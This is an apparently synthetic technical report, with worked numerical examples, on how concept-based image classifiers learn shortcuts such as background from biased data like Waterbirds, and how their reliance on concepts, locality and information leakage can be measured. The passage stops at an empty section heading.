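# How concept-based classifiers learn shortcuts from biased data, and how retraining can reduce their reliance on undesired concepts

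## Concept-based classifiers and the shortcuts in their training data

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on a set of concepts that people can read, such as "hooked beak" or "black wings", and then computes a label from those scores alone. Researchers developed these classifiers, mostly for images, so that a person could check which concepts led to a prediction and correct them. Like other neural networks, however, concept-based classifiers learn patterns that hold in the training images but not elsewhere. If most seabirds in the training photographs appear in front of water, the classifier can learn to treat the concept "beach" as evidence for a seabird. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to delete such concepts from trained classifiers and to retrain the classifiers to rely less on them.

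### The two-stage architecture

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as f(g(x)). Here g is the concept encoder, usually a deep neural network, which turns the input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of concept scores. The inference layer, f, turns those scores into a label. In many models f is a sparse linear layer, in which each label has one weight per concept and most weights are zero. A label's total is the sum of the concept scores, each multiplied by its weight. The label depends on the input only through the concept scores, so a radiologist who disagrees with the score for "bone spur" can overwrite it and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes.

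*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) traces a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow through ProtoPNet, a model of this kind whose concepts are patches of training images instead of words. The encoder reduces the photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each a list of numbers that describes one region. The model also stores ten prototypes for each bird species, each a list of the same kind copied from a patch of a training photograph. For every prototype, the model finds the closest grid cell, at distance d, and computes a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The score is large when some part of the photograph closely matches the prototype. The sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype showing the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 on one showing the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

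For each species, the inference layer then takes a weighted sum of all the prototypes' scores, and it predicts the species with the highest total. Each prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, and a later stage of training refits these weights. At the starting weights, the two head prototypes together contribute 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447, or about 3.23, to "clay-coloured sparrow", and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954, or about −0.53, to "Brewer's sparrow".

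### Image patches and named concepts

The prototype classifiers are ProtoPNet and its successors, such as PIP-Net. They need only image labels for training, plus extra losses that shape the prototypes. Nobody names the concepts in advance, so a person has to look at the patches that best match a prototype and work out what they have in common.

In the other family, concept bottleneck models (CBMs), each concept is a named attribute. Some researchers also call prototype classifiers CBMs. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of CBMs, describes the intermediate concepts as "ideally human-understandable". The word "ideally" is needed because naming a unit after an attribute does not guarantee that the unit's score tracks that attribute.

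Supervised CBMs learn their concepts from annotations. Koh and colleagues used Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated for 312 attributes. Because the annotations are noisy, they took a majority vote within each species (if more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged) and kept 112 attributes. They trained the encoder and the inference layer in three ways: separately, one after the other, and jointly on a weighted sum of concept errors and label errors. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of test birds, the other two about 24%, and an ordinary network 17.5%.

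Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-level labels produced by the vote agree with the annotator's judgement of the individual photograph on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. One cause is that a bird's pose often hides the leg or tail that the label marks as present. They also trained classifiers on the per-image annotations alone. The best of these identified the right species in 37.5% of test images, while widely used CBMs exceed 70%. Noise in the annotations may explain part of that gap. Another part comes from leakage, which is information in a concept's score beyond what the concept's name means.

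Annotating every image is expensive, so many newer CBMs score text concepts with a vision-language model such as CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that measures how well a phrase fits a picture. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), by Mert Yuksekgonul, Maggie Wang and James Zou, introduced a widely used design, Post-hoc CBM, in which the user supplies a list of phrases and training fits only the inference layer. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a spectrum of supervision from human annotation, which gives more control over what the concepts mean, to automatic discovery, which saves labour but leaves people to interpret what the model has learned.

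### What a shortcut is, and why training rewards it

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it where people will use the model. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

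The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that some of the correlations behind shortcuts exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of waterbirds. Whether a correlation is a shortcut also depends on the task. The background is a shortcut for classifying birds by anatomy, but it is relevant evidence for classifying them by habitat. An undesired concept is one that a person has decided the model should not use for the task, usually because it is a shortcut.

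Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network to minimise its average error on the training images. That average does not depend on which feature produced a correct answer. If the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature, the network tends to learn it first, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Noise can have the same effect. A bird may be small or half hidden while water fills the rest of the frame, which makes the background the more dependable signal in the training data. Large networks can also memorise the few images that contradict the shortcut, and so reach zero training error without learning the intended feature.

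### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labeled waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

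The images fall into four groups by label and background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the training counts below. The last column shows how a rule that uses only the background would perform.

| Group | Training images | "Water means waterbird, land means landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right on all |
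| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong on all |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong on all |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right on all |

The background rule classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) correctly without using any information about the bird, but it misclassifies every image in two groups. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero. A classifier that recognised the birds themselves and was right 90% of the time in every group would have a worst-group accuracy of 90%, but its average accuracy on the training set would be five percentage points lower than the background rule's. Training that minimises average error would therefore not favour this classifier over the background rule.

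Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on these data. After one pass through the training set, it classified 86.2% of the training images correctly but only 7.1% of those in its worst group, which is close to what the background rule would give. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy on new images was then 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, but the average is high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training set, so the rare combinations count for little. The long training had evidently taught the network something about birds, but it was still much less accurate on new images of the rare combinations than on those it had trained on.

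Kirichenko and colleagues tested such a network, a ResNet-50 that reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data without the correlation between bird and background. They then trained a network on a version of the dataset in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary test images but stayed at 94% on grey ones. These networks had learned the features of the birds, and their errors came largely from the weight the final layer gave to the background.

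That is encouraging for repairing models by retraining, though it has limits. The networks in this experiment had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and may have learned some bird features from it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on composite images, with a simple handwritten digit as the shortcut in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers could still recover the harder feature from the network's internal values in most cases, but not reliably when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck.

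### Other datasets with known shortcuts

Waterbirds is artificial, and researchers usually also test on other datasets. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs in natural photographs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, because 22,880 of the photographs show blond women and only 1,387 show blond men. ISIC contains images of benign and malignant skin lesions, with artefacts such as rulers, ink marks and coloured patches. The coloured patches appear only on benign lesions, according to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023).

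Worst-group accuracy can be measured on very few images. CelebA's test set has 180 images of blond men, so a single changed prediction moves the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

### Why people expected concepts to help

People hoped that concept-based models would resist shortcuts largely because the models are readable. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) explains that ProtoPNet's decision layer is a simple linear model whose only inputs are the prototypes, which correspond to real parts of training images. A person who finds a patch of bamboo among the evidence for "landbird" can remove it. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) describes the same potential in CBMs, where an expert can filter the list of concepts.

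Koh and colleagues also offered a statistical argument. Many species share an attribute such as black wings. If each species has its own typical background, images of black wings will show many backgrounds, and the encoder gains little by using any one of them. To test this, they made TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species has one kind of background during training (robins against the sky, for example) and a different one at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint CBM 48.2%. The ordinary network had been slightly more accurate on unaltered CUB, so the concepts gave some protection, but the CBM's error rate on the concepts themselves was 6.9%, about twice its rate on CUB.

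The argument depends on the concepts being less correlated with the background than the label is, and Koh and colleagues warned that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The Waterbirds dataset does not meet this condition. A beak shape that only waterbirds have will appear in front of water in about 95% of its training images, as does the label "waterbird". It makes no difference if many waterbird species share the attribute, because nearly all of their training images have water backgrounds.

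Results on Waterbirds support this. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, trained one model from each family on it. PIP-Net had an average accuracy of 92.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 71.9%, in the same range as ordinary networks. Post-hoc CBM had an average accuracy of 63.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 25.8%. Its most heavily weighted concepts for "waterbird" included "harbor" and "lake" as well as "gull-like body", and those for "landbird" included "forest" and "tree". Enouen and Galhotra had deliberately included scene words in the list of available concepts, but the model learned their large weights during training.

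A shortcut is easy to find when it is one of the model's named concepts. However, only the inference layer is readable. The encoder that produces the concept scores is as opaque as any other neural network, and it can use the background of an image to score a concept called "hooked beak". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) identifies a limitation of all CBMs: researchers still have no systematic way to establish whether a model has learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations.

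## What it means for a model to rely on an undesired concept

### Spurious, undesired, or undesired for some classes only

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, for example because a third variable drives both. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word in that sense. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm if used (28%), or would not be used by a person doing the same task (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

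These reasons can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and night-time brightness, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough that a model could predict tides from the light fairly well. Failure to generalise is also an incomplete criterion unless the new data is specified, because a correlation may hold in photographs from another city but not in those from another continent.

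For retraining, the most useful sense of "spurious" is also the most common one, failure to generalise, which defines a shortcut. Anyone with suitable test data can check whether a concept generalises, but someone has to decide whether it is undesired. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may keep a spurious concept that they know will work well in practice, or remove a sound one to see what the model would use instead. A person may also rule out a concept that predicts well everywhere. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a résumé-screening program, which should not base its scores on the applicant's gender.

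Whether a concept is undesired can depend on the class. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, note that snow may be useful evidence for the class "winter" even if a user wants to rule it out for "dog" or "wolf". Their method, ProtoPDebug, therefore keeps a separate list of forbidden concepts for each class. Users can also forbid a concept for every class, which suits image artefacts. Enouen and Galhotra instead ask the expert whether to keep or remove each concept for the whole task. This takes less of the expert's time, but the expert cannot allow snow for "winter" while forbidding it for "dog" or "wolf".

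Some rules about which concepts a classifier should use depend on the individual image. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue when it is visible and by the ears when it is not. A list of forbidden concepts could not express this rule, even if each class had its own list.

### Encoding a concept and relying on it

A model encodes a concept if its internal values contain information about the concept. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from those values. A model relies on a concept if changing only that concept would change its prediction. The degree of reliance is how much the prediction changes. For example, a bird classifier that does not rely on the background gives the same label when only the background changes.

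A model can encode a concept without relying on it. Fel and colleagues trained an image network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background perfectly predicted the label. Adding a penalty for relying on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to at least 93%, yet with some forms of the penalty a probe could still detect the background almost perfectly. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of reliance. A failed probe does not rule out reliance, because the model may encode the concept in a form the probe cannot detect.

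*BiasFlow* (2026) draws a related distinction between observational probes, which measure statistical dependence, and interventional probes, which alter part of the model's internal representation to test whether the prediction changes. It treats intervention as the stronger evidence. The distinction matters for concept-based models because a readable list of concepts mainly shows what the model encodes, while the weights in the inference layer show which concept scores affect the label.

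### Direct and indirect reliance

A model relies on a concept directly if the inference layer gives that concept a non-zero weight. It relies on the concept indirectly if the concept's signal reaches the label through the score of some other concept. A small invented model shows the difference. It has two concepts, "beak" (a seabird's beak) and "beach", and it computes a total for "waterbird":

total = 2 × beak + 1 × beach

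Suppose that the "beach" score is 1 on every water background and 0 on every land background. The "beak" score is less pure, because the encoder learned it from photographs like those in Waterbirds:

beak = 0.6 × true beak + 0.4 × water

Here "true beak" is 1 if the bird has a seabird's beak and 0 otherwise, and "water" is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. Substituting the second formula into the first gives 1.2 × true beak + 1.8 × water. Changing the background from land to water raises the total by 1.8, of which 1.0 comes through "beach" and 0.8 through "beak".

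| Image | Total, full model | Total, "beach" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Landbird on water | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 |

In the full model, a landbird on water has a higher total than a waterbird on land, so no cut-off can classify all four kinds of image correctly. With the cut-off at 1.5, halfway between the two common groups, the model gets both rare groups wrong.

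Deleting "beach" ends the direct reliance. The total is now 1.2 × true beak + 0.8 × water, so swapping the background still changes it by 0.8, even though "beak" is the only concept left. If the cut-off moves to 1.0, which is again halfway between the common groups, all four totals fall on the correct side. If it stays at 1.5, the model still misclassifies every waterbird on land.

The remaining 0.8 can still determine the label when the evidence from the bird is weak. Suppose a wing half hides a waterbird's beak, so that "true beak" is 0.5. The total is then 0.6 on land and 1.4 on water. With the cut-off at 1.0, the model labels the same bird a landbird on land and a waterbird on water.

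Indirect reliance is one of two reasons Enouen and Galhotra give for why deletion may not be enough. The other is that a model that depended heavily on the deleted concepts may perform badly without them. Researchers have recently tested CBMs for this kind of hidden signal. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept annotations among the training images and retrain the model. The annotations then carry no information about the image or its label, so a model that predicts only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and any higher accuracy is evidence of leakage. In a second test, researchers replace a trained model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy falls, the inference layer was relying on information outside those values.

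*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a third test, which swaps the encoders of independently trained CBMs that use the same list of concepts. An inference layer should fail with another encoder if it depends on information that its own encoder represents in the scores in a way other encoders don't. On CUB, with full concept annotations, the swap reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a synthetic task, models trained with little weight on the concept annotations had nearly perfect accuracy with their own encoders but fell to chance after the swap.

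These tests are better at finding arbitrary codes than shared shortcuts. If two encoders learned from the same biased photographs and both mix water into the "beak" score, each will probably work well with the other's inference layer. The invented model would also pass the test with true values. With "beach" deleted, correct beak scores give totals of 2 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird, so accuracy stays at 100%.

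### Measuring reliance

Researchers use several measures of reliance, which give conflicting results even for the invented model. The table shows the results of four of them for the version without "beach", with the cut-off at 1.0.

| Measure | What it requires | Result without "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Label and background of each test image | 100% |
| Weight times activation of "beach" | Only the model and an image | 0 |
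| Share of a concept's activation that falls on the bird | An outline of the bird | Up to 100% |
| Background swap | Pairs of images that differ only in background | Total moves by 0.8, no label changes |

Benchmarks mostly use **worst-group accuracy**. Enouen and Galhotra used it to judge their retraining methods, on the grounds that the concepts their users marked as undesired matched the known shortcuts in the data. It would help little with an undesired concept that the dataset's groups do not record. Group labels are also expensive and, according to *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), unavailable in realistic settings. Methods described as not needing them often still use a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop training. Each additional yes-or-no shortcut also doubles the number of groups. For the skin-lesion dataset ISIC, Enouen and Galhotra counted 128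 groups and reported a different measure.

Even with complete labels, worst-group accuracy does not show why a model makes errors. It may be low because the birds in the rare group happen to be small or half-hidden, and then swapping the background would change little. It may also be high even though the background still affects the score, as in the invented model. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports both worst-group accuracy and accuracy on the images where the shortcut and label agree, because a correction can improve results on the rare groups while making correct predictions wrong.

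A method's measured performance also depends on the dataset used to test it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark performed poorly on another, and that some benchmarks did not meaningfully measure a method's performance.

Average accuracy is an even worse guide to how much a model relies on an undesired concept. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) studies language models that made predictions from patient records containing a field that was a proxy for the patient's group. In one condition, the models' accuracy differed by only about two percentage points, while their reliance on the proxy differed by 16.7.

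Group labels are more informative when researchers also look at the direction of the errors. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers, as a screening step before more resource-intensive tests. Applied to bird images, the method would compare how often a model mislabels landbirds as waterbirds on water backgrounds and on land backgrounds. A general weakness on landbirds would raise both rates, whereas reliance on water would mainly raise the rate on water backgrounds.

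Bontempelli and colleagues define a prototype's relevance to a prediction as its weight multiplied by its activation on the image. This measure needs no annotations, but it captures only direct reliance. For example, without "beach", the invented model's prediction for a waterbird on water appears to rely entirely on "beak", which contributes 2.0, even though 0.8 of that comes from the water.

The measure can also be zero for an image whose classification depends heavily on the concept. In the full model, a waterbird on land has a "beach" activation of 0, so "beach" contributes nothing to its total. But its total of 1.2 is below the cut-off because the beach is missing, and a water background would raise it to 3.0.

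Several alternatives measure how the output responds when an internal value is changed, deleted or swapped with that of another image. Fel and colleagues proved that, for a linear inference layer, all the measures they considered are zero exactly when the layer gives no weight to the concept's direction. This direction is the pattern of internal values along which the concept varies, and choosing it matters more than choosing the formula. They estimated the direction of "background" by showing the network 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the differences in its internal values. In the invented model, the same procedure gives a difference of 0.4 in "beak" and 1 in "beach". Multiplying by the weights gives 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 = 1.8. The result is still 0.8 after "beach" is removed, so the procedure also detects the indirect reliance through "beak".

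**Share of activation on the object.** For prototype classifiers, researchers often check where in the image a prototype is active. *Diverse by Design* (2026) defines background bias as the activation outside the object's outline divided by the total activation. If a prototype's activations total 10 across an image of a bird, and 2 of that is outside the bird's outline, its background bias is 20%.

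Similar versions of this measure can lead to different conclusions about the same models. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared three kinds of prototype classifier on CUB. ProtoPool had the largest share of highlighted area on the background and ProtoPNet the smallest, but the average activation inside the bird minus the average outside was nearly identical for all three. The formulas suggest that this is because the second measure averages over the active pixels in each region, so it does not depend on how many there are. For example, if 10 of 100 highlighted pixels lie on the background in one model and 50 of 100 in another, and all are equally strong, the background shares are 10% and 50%, but the difference in averages is zero for both.

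The location a heat map highlights is also an unreliable guide to what a score depends on. A prototype's heat map is enlarged from a coarse grid deep inside the network, and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that the assumption that grid cells match image regions is easy to invalidate. A user would want locality, meaning that a concept's score depends only on the part of the input that shows the concept.

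Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this on CUB. They drew a box around the region where the most active prototype responded, then altered only the pixels outside the box to lower the prototype's activation. ProtoPNet's activation fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. In TesNet, a related model, activation fell by only 3.4%, but accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.8%. These results show that pixels outside the box can change the score. Because Sacha and colleagues searched for the most damaging alterations, they did not measure how much an ordinary change of background would change it.

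The share on the object can also overstate how much a model relies on the background, because a prototype that lies entirely on bamboo has no effect on the label if its weight is zero.

Swapping the background is the test closest to the definition of reliance, and it measures direct and indirect reliance together. Fel and colleagues tested their models on 256 birds, each shown on both water and land. Recording the change in the score is useful, as well as counting the labels that change. In the invented model without "beach", a swap changes no labels when the beak is fully visible, so only the 0.8 change in the total score reveals the reliance.

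It is difficult to change only the background of an image. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) compares 915 images of objects cut out on white with images of the same objects in their original scenes. A classifier that used features from DINOv2, a large image network, was 43.3 percentage points less accurate on the original scenes, and one that used another network's features was 13.3 points less accurate. The scenes also included neighbouring objects and things that partly covered the target, and the experiment did not separate their effects from that of the background.

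Such a drop need not come from a shortcut, either. *BiasFlow* notes that interventional tests rarely distinguish a feature that a model uses as a shortcut from one that merely interferes with recognition. The direction of the errors can also help separate these cases. If a classifier uses water as evidence for "waterbird", moving birds onto water should cause errors mainly among landbirds, whereas clutter that only obscures the bird should cause errors among both landbirds and waterbirds.

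## How shortcuts hide inside concepts with sound names

In the invented model, part of the "beak" score came from the water behind the bird. Two failures can produce such scores in real concept encoders. The encoder can lose locality, as when it computes "tail colour" from the bird's head and body, or the score can leak information beyond whether the concept is present.

Either failure can occur without the other. An encoder that always predicts the tail colour correctly, but does so from the head's pixels, lacks locality without leaking anything. If an encoder uses only the tail's pixels but gives long black tails a slightly higher "black tail" score than short ones, it leaks the tail's length even though it is local.

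### Three tests of locality

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine the concept. For "red fruit" in a photograph, the region is the fruit's pixels. Raman and colleagues devised three tests, each changing the input in a different way, to check whether a concept's score depends on anything outside its region.

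The adversarial test alters the pixels outside the region to change the concept's score as much as possible. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the result is the largest change found, averaged over concepts. A result of 1 means that pixels irrelevant to the concept can move its score from one extreme to the other. Raman and colleagues call this measure "locality leakage", but this report uses "leakage" in a different sense.

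The altered images may look unrealistic, so the swap test uses only real ones. It compares each image's score for a concept with the scores of other images in the dataset that have the same true value for that concept, and records the largest difference. But the region showing the concept also differs between real photographs, so the test picks up ordinary recognition errors as well as lost locality.

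The masking test blacks out part of an image and measures how much a concept's score changes. If the encoder respects locality, the score should change a lot when the mask covers the concept's own region and hardly at all when it covers the region of an unrelated concept.

Raman and colleagues began with simple drawings in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others, so no shape could serve as a shortcut for predicting another. Convolutional encoders with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy on these drawings, but the adversarial test gave at least 0.4 for every encoder and more than 0.9 for those with seven layers. Deeper encoders did worse even when Raman and colleagues held constant either the number of parameters or the area of the image that each unit could respond to. In plain fully connected networks, extra layers did not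 raise the result. Weight decay and adversarial training could not bring the result below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the masking results for the same seven-layer encoder (first row below) show that it mostly used the right shape. Carefully chosen changes to pixels elsewhere could overturn its scores, but blacking out another shape barely changed them. Adversarial sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that an encoder relies on a shortcut in ordinary images.

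The masking results were much worse on bird photographs. CUB records the centre of each body part, and Raman and colleagues blacked out the pixels around it. They also ran tests on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Data | Model | Change in score, own region masked | Change in score, unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
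| Drawings | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On CUB, masking the part that a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113, and masking an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was blacked out. Filling the masked area with average colours instead of black gave similar results. For the label-free CBM, which learns its concept scores from CLIP instead of human annotations, masking the described part had almost the same effect as masking an unrelated one.

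Raman and colleagues recommend models with richer concept representations because these did better on the adversarial test (0.724 on the drawings, against 1.000 for the standard CBM; lower is better). One such model, the concept embedding model, describes each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The masking results make the recommendation doubtful, because this model's scores on the drawings changed almost as much when the mask covered the wrong shape as when it covered the right one.

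The masks on CUB covered parts of the birds, not the background, so they do not show that "tail colour" depends on water or sky. TravelingBirds provides better evidence, because new backgrounds roughly doubled the concept error rate.

### Predicting a concept without using it

An encoder can predict the colour of a bird's tail without using the tail itself, because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) gives the example that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails. CUB's species-level labels may also lead the encoder to rely on other parts of the image, because when the tail isn't visible, it can match the label "black tail" only by using the rest of the picture.

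Raman and colleagues derived a bound on how well an encoder can do this. Call a value of another concept a clue if it nearly settles the concept in question, as "black wings" might for "black tail". Suppose that the encoder recognises the other concepts perfectly and that s clues are available. Each clue is right at least 1 − α of the time when it is present, and each is present in at least a fraction β of the images. Then some rule that uses only the clues achieves

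error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The first term accounts for misleading clues, and the second for images with no clue. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the second term is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, and the bound is about 0.08. An encoder could therefore score "black tail" correctly on about 92% of photographs without using any pixels from the tail. With five clues the bound would be 0.22, and with twenty it would be 0.05. If the encoder makes errors on the other concepts at a rate δ, the bound rises by δ.

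The second term treats the clues as independent. If all ten clues always appeared together, 70% of the images would contain none of them, instead of 3%. Bird colours tend to occur together, so ten real clues are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. The general point still holds, because a few reliable and common clues are enough.

An encoder can also predict a concept from the background. If every waterbird in the Waterbirds training set had a seabird's beak and no landbird did, an encoder that scored the beak from the background alone would be right on 95% of the images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar concept accuracy, 95.2%, for a standard CBM on CUB. A concept accuracy this high is therefore no evidence that the encoder uses the concept.

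More varied training data should make clues less reliable and force the encoder to use the concept itself. To test this, Raman and colleagues kept only a share of the combinations of concept values in each training set. With half of the combinations, the swap test result had fallen to 0.06 on the drawings and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. But keeping more combinations also meant keeping more images, so part of the improvement may come from having more data.

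*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a model that deliberately uses clues. It learns typical combinations of attributes, such as black wings with a black body, and shifts each concept's probability towards the combinations that fit the image. Its concept accuracy on CUB was 96.1%, nearly one percentage point above the standard CBM. Such inference works as long as the correlation holds wherever people use the model, which is reasonable to expect for a crow's wings and tail but not for a beak and a beach.

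### What counts as leakage

Researchers define leakage with mutual information, I(A;B), which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. It is zero when A and B are independent. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage, where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the label. Task leakage occurs when the score carries more information about the label than the true value does, or I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). Leakage between concepts occurs when the score for one concept carries more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does, or I(Ĉ₁;C₂) > I(C₁;C₂).

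The invented model's "beak" score was 0.6 × true beak + 0.4 × water. The four combinations of bird and background therefore score 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the score reveals the background exactly. With the group sizes of the Waterbirds training set, the score carries 0.82 bits of information about the background, the maximum possible. The true beak carries 0.54 bits, because beak and background usually go together. Under these definitions, the difference of nearly 0.3 bits is leakage between the concepts "beak" and "beach".

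Task leakage, however, is zero, because the true beak already determines the label in this model and no score can add information about it. If "beach" were not on the list of concepts, neither definition would detect the water in the "beak" score, even though swapping the background changes the model's output. In real data, a single attribute rarely determines the label, so the background usually does add information. Still, a model can pass a test for task leakage and have a shortcut inside a concept.

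### Why graded scores leak

The best-known demonstration of leakage is in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, and a model that used only those values could do no better than chance.

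They trained the encoder first, without showing it which digits were odd. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two concept scores. This network was right on 69% of the test images.

The scores carried this information because they were probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers ("soft" scores). An encoder that has learned to answer "no" still gives images slightly different probabilities, depending on how far each lies from the boundary where the answer would become "yes". For example, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The scores therefore preserve some of the layout of the data. In this experiment, the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

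*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler case, with four clusters of points on a plane at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "above zero", and the clusters' labels, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Knowing whether a point is above zero doesn't help predict its label. But if the encoder converts height to a probability with the sigmoid function, the clusters have typical scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, which are enough to tell the labels apart.

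When Lockhart and colleagues gave a classifier the soft scores, it was right on 86% of the points. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy to 50%. On a version of the digit task, it lowered accuracy from 67% to 51%. *GlanceNets* (2022), which proposed a concept-based model designed to prevent leakage, uses another version of the digit task as a standard check. The encoder learns from 4s and 5s, and any accuracy above 50% on the other digits counts as leakage.

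Concepts can help predict the label even when they have nothing to do with the task. Mahinpei and colleagues also drew random boundaries through the space of images and used the side each image fell on as a "concept". With 100 of these meaningless concepts, soft scores predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy. Yes-or-no scores still reached 78%, so rounding does not guarantee that a long list of concepts carries only the information described by their names.

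### Joint training and missing concepts

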